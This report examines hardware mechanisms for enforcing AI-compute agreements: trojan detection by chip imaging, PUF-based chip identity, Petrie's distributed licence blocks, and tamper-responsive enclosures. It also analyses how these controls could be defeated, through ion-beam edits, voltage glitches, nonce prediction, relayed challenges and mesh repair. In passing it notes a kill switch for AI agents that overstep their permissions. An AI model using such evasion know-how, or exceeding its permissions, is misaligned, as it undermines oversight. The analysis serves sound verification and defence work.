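A more direct check is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the main public test of this method, used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" altered the layout files instead. The genuine chips then differed from their files just as tampered chips would.

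The red team worked with standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each do a simple job such as reversing a signal. It made ten changes at random positions in each file, so that the chip seemed to have four extra logic cells and six replaced ones. The four chips had about 3.4 million cells in total.

A "blue team" then searched for the changes without knowing where they were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with others of the same type.

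| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms, and on that chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells.

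These are good results for small chips, but they would be hard to repeat on an accelerator. The inspected part of the 28 nm chip covered just under one square millimetre. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre die, and the accelerator's smaller features would require sharper images. A chip with ten billion cells would also produce about 2.5 million false alarms at the rate found on the 28 nm chip.

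*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests ways to speed up inspection. Inspectors could run many microscopes at once, or strip several copies of a chip to different depths to image all the layers at the same time. They could also scan only the security circuits, but this would miss a trojan elsewhere on the die, such as one that makes the arithmetic circuits ignore an order to halt.

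### Cells that look alike

Because the red team chose its replacement cells at random, most of them looked different from the originals. A real attacker would choose cells that looked the same. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published images to find out how many such cells there were.

They reduced each type of cell to the pattern of its vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots from the back of the chip, and combined up to 50 examples of each type to remove noise. They then scored pairs of cells by the share of dots that matched. In the 28 nm library (the set of standard cells available to designers on that process), five pairs of cells with different functions scored a perfect 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had none.

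Most of the look-alikes were cells with opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. A sharper picture of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose dots are in the same places. Some microscope methods can reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but using them across a whole die would be expensive.

Dorschel and colleagues then designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. In a governed chip, a change like this could let ordinary software read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers never manufactured the altered processor. Their backdoor was also always active, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it. A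 version that stayed hidden until the attacker triggered it would take many more swaps.

The study also improved detection, with a method that found all 24 replaced cells in the 2023 test, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright specks as vias. No method based on vias can distinguish cells with identical via patterns.

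Designers can avoid those cells. When the researchers excluded the nine cell types involved from their 28 nm processor, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer look like anything in the approved design. Any governed chip should use this precaution, but it would not stop a factory from changing how a cell behaves by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon.

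Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alikes will be more common on newer processes. This is plausible because smaller cells leave less room for variety, but their study included only one library as small as 28 nm. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on manufactured chips from the processes used for leading accelerators.

The closest work is a contest that Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues ran on layouts for a 7 nm process. Four teams with 23 designers spent about 3,240 hours making layouts harder to alter, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit, which suggests that trojans are difficult to prevent at 7 nm. The contest involved only design files, so it does not show whether a microscope would find the trojans in a manufactured chip.

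### Relabelled chips and replaced parts

A state could also substitute a different chip instead of altering the approved chip's circuits. Counterfeiters commonly grind the markings off old chips and print new markings on them. The owner of governed chips might re-mark cheap chips in the same way, put them in a registered data centre, and move the real ones somewhere secret.

A chip can also be more powerful than its stated specifications, as NVIDIA's mining card was. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might give false performance figures, which would make any estimate of a data centre's computing capacity unreliable. Inspectors could catch large discrepancies by comparing the new chip with known ones, or scan its circuits to estimate its performance more precisely.

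Parts outside the die are easier to replace. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours putting the governance functions in the network card, which carries data between servers, because a third party could build one without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon already puts its own network cards in NVIDIA racks. But if a regulator can install a new card, the owner may be able to remove it. A state could also divert some accelerators before anyone fitted the governing part. The paper notes that this is harder when the governing circuits are on the accelerator's die, because the same masks print both.

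### Identity from manufacturing differences

Inspectors can check for substitutes by authenticating each chip. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so authentication should depend on physical properties of the silicon, as it does with a physically unclonable function (PUF).

One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before anything has written to it. Tiny differences between its transistors determine which, and most cells settle the same way every time. Suppose a chip reads 1,000 cells and 5% of them change from one start-up to the next. Two readings from that chip would differ in about 50 places, while readings from two different chips would differ in about 500. Error correction removes the small differences, so the chip can rebuild the same secret key whenever it starts.

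At the factory, the chip calculates a public key from its secret and sends it to a registry, which also records the chip's model and owner. An inspector can later verify the chip's identity by checking its signed answer to a random challenge against the registered key.

Checking each chip's signature against a registry would expose a cheap chip with an expensive chip's label, because it could not produce the right signature. It would also expose a replaced network card or security controller if the registry recorded which accelerator each one belonged to. The accelerator could also stay off until the card or controller registered to it had signed a challenge. Someone would then have to approve every repair, and a state might try to abuse that process. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips also check one another's certificates before working together, which would make it harder to slip an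 ungoverned chip into a governed cluster.

A PUF cannot reveal a trojan, however, because a chip with a trojan still has its own manufacturing differences. It also does not prevent every kind of cloning. A laboratory might read the key while the chip is using it, and an ordinary computer could then give the right answers. The owner could also pass the inspector's challenge to a genuine chip in another building, much as TEE.fail borrowed reports from a GPU in another machine. A time limit on the reply would help only if the other building were far away.

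A factory could undermine the registry by making extra chips and never registering them, or by registering keys that belong to no chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes registering chip factories and some of their machines as well, and sending inspectors to check them. It also proposes that owners send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could keep a working chip by reporting it as broken. To guard against false entries, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

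### When a rival makes the part

China would need an insider or a successful hack to put a trojan in chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Under a treaty, a state might make its own governed chips or help design everyone's. The other parties would worry that it had added a way around the limits, or a hidden switch that could disable their data centres.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has given chip buyers reason to worry. In the 1990s it promoted the Clipper chip as a security device, but the chip contained a backdoor that let officials read private data, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the agency also planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards.

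They suggest that rival states design the security processor together, perhaps starting from an open-source project such as OpenTitan, and justify every choice to one another. Experts can check a processor's logic quite thoroughly this way. Physical defences are harder to check because there is less established theory about them. Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, matching a scanned chip to its published design is an unsolved research problem.

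To check the factory, Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one in every 1,000 finished devices, with detailed imaging of at least some of those. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of selecting at least one of them. But if the trojan was in the masks, every chip would have it, and detection would depend on whether the imaging could reveal it rather than on how many chips were sampled.

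Aarne and Petrie's plan also includes cameras, staff from each bloc inside the factory, and machines that print only the approved design. They expect such measures to make attacking production harder than attacking the chips some other way. That seems right for a few altered batches, but it is less convincing for look-alike cells in the masks. The plan also assumes that a state would let its rivals' inspectors work in its most advanced factories.

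Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a factory could not send sabotaged ones to a particular country. Each state would also want to take samples apart in its own laboratory to look for a hidden off switch, and its engineers would learn a good deal about how to defeat the licence check in the process.

Inspectors would prefer to examine every chip without destroying any. X-rays can show fine detail inside a chip, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, this has so far required a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is much easier but too blurry to reveal a swapped logic cell on a 5 nm chip. It might still show that a package contained the wrong die, so it would be more useful for detecting substituted chips than trojans.

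### Reconfigurable chips and voting

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests running some of the governance logic on an FPGA, whose circuits users configure after manufacture. People at the factory would not know which part of the chip would later check licences, so they would struggle to aim a trojan at it. Users could also load a different but equivalent configuration onto each chip. An FPGA's repetitive structure might also make unexpected changes easier to see in images.

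A trojan could still attack the circuits that load the FPGA's configuration. Mitard's team and others have also used lasers to read secrets from FPGAs. An FPGA would be far too slow to replace the accelerator, and the accelerator's circuits might contain a trojan that keeps the FPGA's commands from taking effect.

Voting among several makers' processors, which could also help against voltage faults, is another remedy. The voting rule determines what one corrupt processor can do:

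| Rule | Can one corrupt processor allow forbidden work? | Can it block permitted work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two may approve | Yes | No |
| Both of two must approve | No | Yes |
| Two of three must approve | No | No |

If two rival blocs each supply a processor and both processors must approve, this prevents cheating but lets either bloc sabotage the other's chips. Two-out-of-three voting solves this only if the third maker is independent of both blocs. The processors may also share a mistake if their makers worked from the same specification. Someone still has to make the circuit that counts the votes, which Aarne and Petrie would protect with nested enclosures from different blocs. The scheme also depends on the accelerator obeying the result.

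Rival states could also move the checks to a part that is easier to make. Knechtel and colleagues review designs that put security circuits in the interposer, the part that connects the dies in a package. Older factories can make interposers, so more countries could produce their own. All data passing between the dies goes through these circuits, which block whatever the rules do not allow. In the designs reviewed, this slowed the system by about 4% on average, though an AI accelerator moves so much data that the slowdown might be larger. The interposer cannot monitor what happens inside a die, but it could cut a processor off from its memory.

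Chips made on older processes are also easier to inspect. The blue team found every change on the chips made at 40 nm and above, and one microscope could image a square millimetre in about two days. A small security part with an open design and no look-alike cells, made on an older process, therefore seems the most practical choice for states that distrust each other. But larger features are also easier to rewire with an ion beam or read with a laser, so the part that is easiest to inspect may also be the easiest for the owner's laboratory to attack.

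## Does spreading the lock across the chip help?

A chip with one licence check gives an attacker one target. In 2025 Petrie proposed an embedded off-switch that would replace the single check with thousands of small locks on the accelerator's die. This would make it much harder to unlock a chip by rewiring it, as long as disabling only some of the locks leaves the chip of little use. The design would help much less against a state that found a weakness common to all the locks.

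### Inside a security block

Petrie calls each lock a security block. It works independently of the others:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip it controls does nothing.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce. The chip's owner passes it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. This signature is the licence.
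4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of the circuit's physical layout. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its piece of essential logic until it receives another licence.

The essential logic can be very simple, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. An ordinary microcontroller on the chip can collect the nonces and hand out the licences, because the blocks' security does not depend on anything outside them.

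The nonce prevents old licences from being reused, because each licence works only with the nonce it was issued for. Petrie's 2024 design used one-way fuses for this and had to record every used licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. After that many, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

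A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip. The adversary that Petrie mainly has in mind is a secret non-state project with $1 billion to spend. The paper treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

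### The odds of 10,000 clean edits

Suppose a laboratory disables the blocks one by one with an ion beam, and each edit leaves the chip usable with probability *p*. If the edits are independent and one failed edit ruins the chip, the chance of unlocking a chip with *n* blocks is *p*ⁿ.

With 10,000 blocks and *p* = 0.999, the chance of freeing a chip is about 0.00005, so the laboratory would ruin more than 20,000 chips for each one it freed. With *p* = 0.9999, the chance rises to about 0.37, or more than one chip in three. The protection therefore depends heavily on how reliable the attacker's tools are, and Petrie does not estimate *p*. The limits of ion beams on a 5 nm chip suggest that early attempts would often fail, but a state can practise, and it might find thicker wires to cut.

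Petrie would place each lock's transistors right beside the logic they control, so that an edit risks damaging both. Each block could also keep several copies of its allowance, so that one edit would not be enough. If every block needed three edits, the chance that all the edits succeed at *p* = 0.9999 would fall from 0.37 to 0.05. At an hour per edit, even 10,000 edits would take one machine about 14 months.

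### When a damaged chip is good enough

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to bypass every block, and in another that bypassing a majority would be enough. The difference matters because AI chips can work with some of their parts switched off. NVIDIA sells the H100 with at most 132 of the die's 144 main processing units enabled, which lets it use dies with a few defects.

Imagine a chip with 100 processing units, each containing 100 blocks, where a bad edit spoils only the unit it is in. At *p* = 0.999, a unit survives all its edits with probability 0.90, so the laboratory would end up with about 90 working units on nearly every chip. In the earlier calculation, it ruined more than 20,000 chips for one success. Many of the blocks should therefore sit in parts that all the units share, such as the routes between them and memory, where a bad edit could stop the whole chip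 from working.

An owner might also leave the locks alone and rewrite a program to avoid the parts of the chip that the locks control. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

The choice of which parts to lock matters. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 running language models and restricted different parts of its memory system. Cutting the shared cache, a small fast memory on the die, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while a model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance during writing but had little effect during reading. Locks that controlled only the cache's size or only its response time could therefore leave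 some AI work almost unaffected. The simulations did not include training, which may matter most for a treaty.

### One cause, 10,000 failures

The odds of breaking each lock multiply only if the locks fail independently. NVIDIA objects in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches "create single points of failure". Petrie's design removes the single point of failure on the chip, but anyone who stole the authority's signing key could still license every block.

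All the blocks might also share a design mistake, and standard tests can miss one. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes a bug in signature hardware that passed the full set of standard tests on a working device. Those tests compare the results for sample inputs with known answers, but correctness also depended on which steps the circuit took. The developers then compared the circuit with a reference program, using random and deliberately difficult inputs, and no errors got through in about 780,000 checks. If a bug made the licence check accept forged signatures, 10,000 copies of the check would add no protection.

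Chipmakers also build in circuits for manufacturing tests, which can load values into registers all over the die. If these circuits reached the allowance counters, an owner who managed to switch test mode back on could fill every counter at once. Leaving the counters out of the test circuits would prevent this but make faulty blocks harder to find.

The blocks also share a power supply, so one voltage glitch reaches them all. Petrie suggests that the blocks run their checks at random times, which would stop a single pulse from defeating every check. But the owner can defeat the checks over several attempts, because a block that has wrongly accepted a licence keeps its allowance while the owner tries again on the rest.

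Suppose each pulse has a 1 in 775 chance of unlocking each remaining block, the Berlin team's success rate on AMD's third-generation EPYC, and a failed pulse does no harm. With a pulse every three seconds, the owner would unlock all 10,000 blocks in a little over six hours on average. Another of Petrie's suggestions, a detector in each block that resets the allowance when it senses a glitch, looks much more important here because failed pulses would then undo the owner's earlier successes.

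Interference on the power supply can also make random numbers predictable. Petrie's blocks would generate random numbers using ring oscillators, which are small loops of logic gates whose timing varies slightly. In 2009 Theodore Markettos and Simon Moore of Cambridge University injected a signal into the power supply of a secure microcontroller with this kind of generator, cutting the number of possible keys from 2^64 to about 3,300. If an owner could narrow the nonces that far, one round of 10,000 licences would cover about 95% of the possible values, and the owner could reuse those licences. The authority could defend against this by refusing to sign a nonce it had seen before. Petrie also proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block.

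### Different kinds of lock

Petrie would put several designs on the same chip so that one flaw wouldn't defeat every block. Some blocks could use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could build each nonce from the block's identifier and a counter in antifuses, instead of using random numbers. Daily licences for five years would use up about 2,000 antifuses per block. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from one shared circuit. An owner who disabled that circuit might stop their counters from advancing.

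Using several block designs helps only if the owner has to defeat most of them. With five designs, a flaw in one would free a fifth of the chip if each design controlled a separate fifth of the processing units, but it would free nothing if every path passed through all five.

One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. A trusted facility stores 10,000 secret random bits in a block's antifuses and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of those bits, and the licence consists of their values. The owner sees these values, so each licence can reveal more of the secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the total.

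A typical request would then include 25 bits that the owner does not know. There are 2^25, or about 34 million, ways to fill them in. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying them all takes 388 days, which Petrie rounds to a year.

This is too optimistic if the block issues a new nonce after each wrong guess, because some requests will contain far fewer unknown bits than others. The owner knows half of the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly, so each of the 50 bits in the answer is right with probability 3/4. All of them are right with probability (3/4)^50, or about once in 1.8 million attempts. At one attempt a second, that takes about three weeks on average.

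In theory, doubling both the stored bits and the number in each licence would fix this by raising the average to about 100,000 years. But even at the original size, 10,000 blocks would need 100 million antifuses, so a chip would probably have room for only a small share of them.

### From paper to silicon

Nobody appears to have built an AI accelerator with locks like these. Ansari judged embedded off-switches technically plausible in April 2026 but said there were no working prototypes. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described chips that need an operating licence as a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years.

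Researchers have developed parts of the idea further. Ma and Forzani cite a code repository for the security block that Petrie and Peter Drotos published in 2026. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote and tested the circuit description of a single kill switch for two GPU designs. The module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. However, it relies on a stored secret key and needs to receive an "off" message, which the chip's owner might be able to block.

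NVIDIA has also announced a product that the press calls a kill switch. It runs on a separate processor and stops AI agents that overstep their permissions (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). It does not lock the accelerator against its owner.

The figure of 40,000 transistors per block is still an estimate because there is no finished chip. Ansari thinks the figure "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors, masking and circuits whose timing does not depend on the data. Such defences take up considerable area and power in smartcards and payment terminals.

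Petrie's main block doesn't need masking because it holds only a public key, but blocks with secret keys do. Every block also needs a good glitch detector. If these additions made each block ten times as large, 10,000 of them would fill 5% of an H100, which a chipmaker would probably resist. A thousand of these larger blocks would fill only 0.5%, but if each could still be defeated with one edit, a laboratory that succeeds at each edit with probability *p* = 0.999 would have a 37% chance of unlocking a chip.

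Quantum-resistant blocks could be harder to fit. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* describes a unit that fills 98.5% of a mid-range FPGA. That unit checks signatures, but it also creates them and sets up encryption keys. A block that only checked signatures could be smaller, but probably not small enough to repeat thousands of times.

The owner may also object to the scheme. Ten thousand nonces total 160 kilobytes in each round of licensing, and a state might fear that its data was hidden in some of those random-looking numbers. Petrie acknowledges the concern but puts the output at about 10 kilobytes, which is enough nonces for only about 600 blocks.

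Ansari's other main criticism is that the blocks are exposed across the die, with no single barrier around them. For international verification, Ansari prefers a separate processor inside a hardened enclosure, where designers can concentrate their defences, although that processor then becomes a single point of failure. A chip could have both distributed blocks and a hardened enclosure, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the protections for the blocks. A laboratory would then have to get through the enclosure without triggering its alarms before it could start its 10,000 edits.

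## Can an enclosure disable the chip when someone breaks in?

Banks and governments have long kept cryptographic keys in boxes that erase them when someone breaks in, and no one has publicly reported getting through the walls of the best ones. But those boxes hold small processors that give off little heat, while an enclosure for a governed chip would have to hold one that produces as much heat as a small room heater. The enclosure would also have to do more than erase keys, because a chip without its keys can still do arithmetic.

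### Inside a security module

A hardware security module is a small sealed computer that stores keys and uses them for its owner. Its main defence is a mesh of fine conducting tracks that covers the whole box. A circuit inside measures the mesh continuously. If someone drills through a track, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the keys.

The smallest hole that a mesh is sure to detect depends on the width of its tracks. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues show in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that if two layers of tracks leave no gaps, a drill twice as wide as a track must cut one. If the gaps are as wide as the tracks, the drill has to be three times as wide as a track. A payment-industry standard asks for tracks about 0.15 mm wide, which corresponds to a 0.3 mm drill when there are no gaps.

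IBM's module has four layers of tracks printed on a flexible wrapping, with at most 0.3 mm between tracks on the most sensitive layer. Opaque resin surrounds the wrapping, so anyone who removes the resin is likely to tear the tracks. The layout also differs between devices, so an attacker cannot learn it by studying another device.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A light sensor detects when the enclosure is opened, and a voltage sensor detects glitches. Temperature sensors are included partly because very cold memory can keep its contents for a while after the power goes off, which would give a thief time to read the keys.

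This kind of enclosure needs a battery to power both the alarm and the memory that holds the keys, from the factory onwards. If the battery runs down, the memory goes blank and the keys are lost. Manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration could set off the alarm. IBM specified one model for use only between 10 and 35°C, but the water that cools a Rubin rack is at 45°C.

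Erasing the keys when someone breaks in matters more than the strength of the enclosure's walls. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, cite a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the NSA said an expert using brute force could open the best safes within minutes. They note that steel has not become much harder since.

### What the top certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, and level 4 is its highest rating. A level 4 module must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also stay secure at abnormal voltages and temperatures and include protection against fault injection.

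A module either passes or fails the standard, and the result doesn't estimate how long a state laboratory would need to break in. The standard mentions side channels, but when it took effect, the US standards agency had not approved any test metrics for them. It also requires only that the module erase its secrets, not that it stop working permanently.

Modules with the same rating can have very different meshes in their walls. HP's Atalla module reached level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, with a much coarser mesh than IBM's. Its tracks were 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. The HP module also received a level 3 certificate, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

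In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. It reported no known public break of any of them. FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, so an older level 4 rating does not mean that a product has passed the current standard.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, also knew of no successful real-world attack on the most advanced modules. Attacks on less advanced devices have succeeded. In 2008, researchers used needles to get past the tamper sensors of two payment terminals and could read card details and PINs. Manufacturers tend to keep their designs secret, so the lack of known attacks on the most advanced modules is weaker evidence of security than it would be if the designs were public.

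The best-known attack on a level 4 module, the IBM 4758, exploited the banking software running inside it and left the enclosure intact. Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two of Anderson's students at Cambridge, carried it out in 2001. The software let a user create thousands of keys and obtain a test value for each. Bond and Clayton could therefore search for 16,384 keys at once and stop when they found one, which cut the expected work about 16,384-fold. They then used that key to make the software export the others. The attack required an insider with one particular permission, 20 minutes with the device, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The module's certificate covered the hardware and its basic firmware but not the banking software.

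A governed chip could fail in the same way if its licensing rules, update process or maintenance commands were flawed, however good its enclosure was.

### A wall that doubles as a key

Immler and colleagues built an enclosure that needs no battery. A flexible circuit board covers the electronics, and a processor underneath measures the capacitance between the board's tracks. This capacitance varies slightly from one cover to another, which lets the cover serve as a physically unclonable function. When the device starts, it derives a key from the measurements and uses it to decrypt its data. If someone has drilled through the cover while the power was off, the measurements will have changed, so the device will derive the wrong key and fail to decrypt its data.

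The researchers made 115 covers and drilled into several of them. Each cover provides 128 measurements, arranged in 8 columns of 16. A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one track in each direction, which spoils a full column and a full row. These share one measurement, so at least

16 + 8 − 1 = 23

are lost. Each contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker who somehow knew all the others would still have about 80 bits to guess. Reconnecting the cut tracks reduced the damage:

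| Hole | Measurements lost | Bits to guess | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 mm, no repair | At least 23 | 80 | About 10^24 |
| 5 mm, repaired | 18 | 62 | About 5 × 10^18 |
| 0.3 mm, repaired | 8 | 28 | About 200 million |

A computer could try 200 million values quickly, so the key alone does not protect against a careful repair. But a second kind of capacitance measurement still showed the damage in both repaired covers and would have raised an alarm. The researchers had also made the 5 mm hole easier to repair by fixing some tracks from the inside before they fitted the cover. They lacked the tools to try patching one cover with a piece of another, but a state laboratory could try this.

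The measurements must change when someone drills the wall but not when the temperature changes. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, because error correction that allows for temperature can also hide some damage. Immler and colleagues tested three covers from −20 to +60°C and found the drift small enough to correct. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3, not level 4.

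More sensitive measurements could make repairs harder to hide. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) monitor a conventional mesh by sending signals along it and analysing the echoes. In their tests, the system detected every one of several advanced attacks, including probing and very fine soldering.

### Radio waves and moving walls

A mesh is hard to wrap around a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal server case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so inserting even a thin needle changes the signal.

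The test lasted 10 days and used a running server, with its fans on and its processor load varying. A robot repeatedly pushed a needle 1 mm thick through 117 holes, to a depth of 40 mm. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the holes, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

These figures exclude about 50 more holes in a shaded part of the case, where the antennas gave poor coverage. The method also can't detect intrusions within about a centimetre of the walls, and the server's circuit board is mounted close to the bottom. The team tested only metal needles and suggested that a plastic one carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

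An attacker might also imitate the expected radio signal. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 small reflectors that the system can switch unpredictably, so that an attacker does not know what signal to forge. They also wanted to use a narrower range of radio frequencies, because the original method's 7-gigahertz range could break spectrum rules. They detected a thin needle at all 250 positions in a desktop computer when they used the full range. With a 20-megahertz range and the panel in a fixed setting, they missed it at 77% of positions at one frequency. When they tried 50 random settings, the miss rate at that frequency ranged from 36% to 70%.

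In 2022, Götte and Scheuermann proposed protecting a stationary computer by spinning a coarse mesh around it. At 1,000 revolutions a minute, a point 10 cm from the axis undergoes more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity, so a person couldn't rotate with the mesh while tampering with it. If someone slows the mesh down, an accelerometer detects the change. An attacker would need a remote-controlled tool that matched the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million. Götte and Scheuermann think such an attack is infeasible, but nobody tried it on their prototype.

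The prototype exceeded 1,000 revolutions a minute when clamped to a workbench. It has a weak spot at the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly. It holds only one or two Raspberry Pi computers, and a rotating cage around a rack of accelerators would be much larger.

### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing the attestation key is enough for some purposes. The chip can then no longer sign reports, so a state that opened it secretly would have to explain why the reports stopped. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator should frequently send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors should investigate if the signal stops.

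An adversary acting openly does not care if the chip goes silent, so Petrie and colleagues treat disabling the accelerator as a separate, optional response. Disabling it matters most for designs such as Petrie's licensed chip, which has no licensing secret to erase. Once an owner has bypassed the license check, that chip's arithmetic circuits will run without any key.

Designers could tie the accelerator to its enclosure by encrypting something it needs, such as its firmware, with a key derived from the enclosure wall. But many chips use the same firmware, so one leaked unencrypted copy could restart all of them. Settings tuned to each chip would be harder to share, although a state might be able to work them out again. Deriving the key can also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors that react within milliseconds.

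*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes three ways to disable the chip permanently:

- **Voltage surge.** Capacitors charge during normal use and discharge into critical circuits when the alarm goes off. This needs no change to the accelerator's die, so it suits existing products. A designer would have to show that the surge reaches the arithmetic circuits and does not just burn out power components that the owner can replace.
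- **Antifuses.** The alarm blows antifuses scattered across the die. This is harder to reverse but has to be part of the original design. It also takes time and power. If each antifuse took 10 microseconds, blowing a million in turn would take 10 seconds, so the chip would have to blow many at once.
- **Reactive material.** A small electrical pulse ignites a layer on the chip, which burns hot enough to destroy it. The paper calls this more experimental.

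*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes eight trials of a cruder version of the third idea, using small explosives on the NVIDIA P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Most used the explosive alone or with a heatsink. Four trials destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and the other three left it intact or had little clear effect. Nobody had connected the explosives to a tamper sensor. A data centre would also need permits, trained staff and a safe container for every unit, which makes this an unlikely choice for thousands of accelerators.

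Antifuses seem the best option for a new design, and a voltage surge seems best for existing hardware. Both need stored energy inside the enclosure, because the owner controls the external power supply. They also need an alarm that works during a sudden loss of voltage, because Mitard's team used one to get past the sensors on AMD's chips. Attackers often have more than one chip, as *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) points out, so they could destroy a few while learning how to keep the rest from being disabled.

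### The cost of a false alarm

A bank whose module erases its keys by mistake can restore them from another module, but an enclosure that destroys an accelerator by mistake costs the owner tens of thousands of dollars.

If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in 100 years on average, a state with 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures would still lose about 100 a year. Putting 72 accelerators in each enclosure would not change the average loss if the enclosures were equally reliable, but each false alarm would destroy a whole rack.

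Showing that an enclosure is this reliable takes a long test. If a test ends with no false alarms, then at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the length of the test. To rule out a rate above one false alarm per 100 years, engineers would need 300 enclosure-years without one, such as 300 enclosures running for a year. The radio test lasted 10 days on one server. Staat and colleagues also set the alarm threshold high enough that no normal reading in that test would exceed it. The absence of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how often they would occur in the next 10 days.

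*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests many independent sensors, each able to set off the response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one. But more sensors also mean more false alarms. If ten sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the enclosure has one every 100 years. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms, but it would also let an attacker trigger one sensor without setting off the response.

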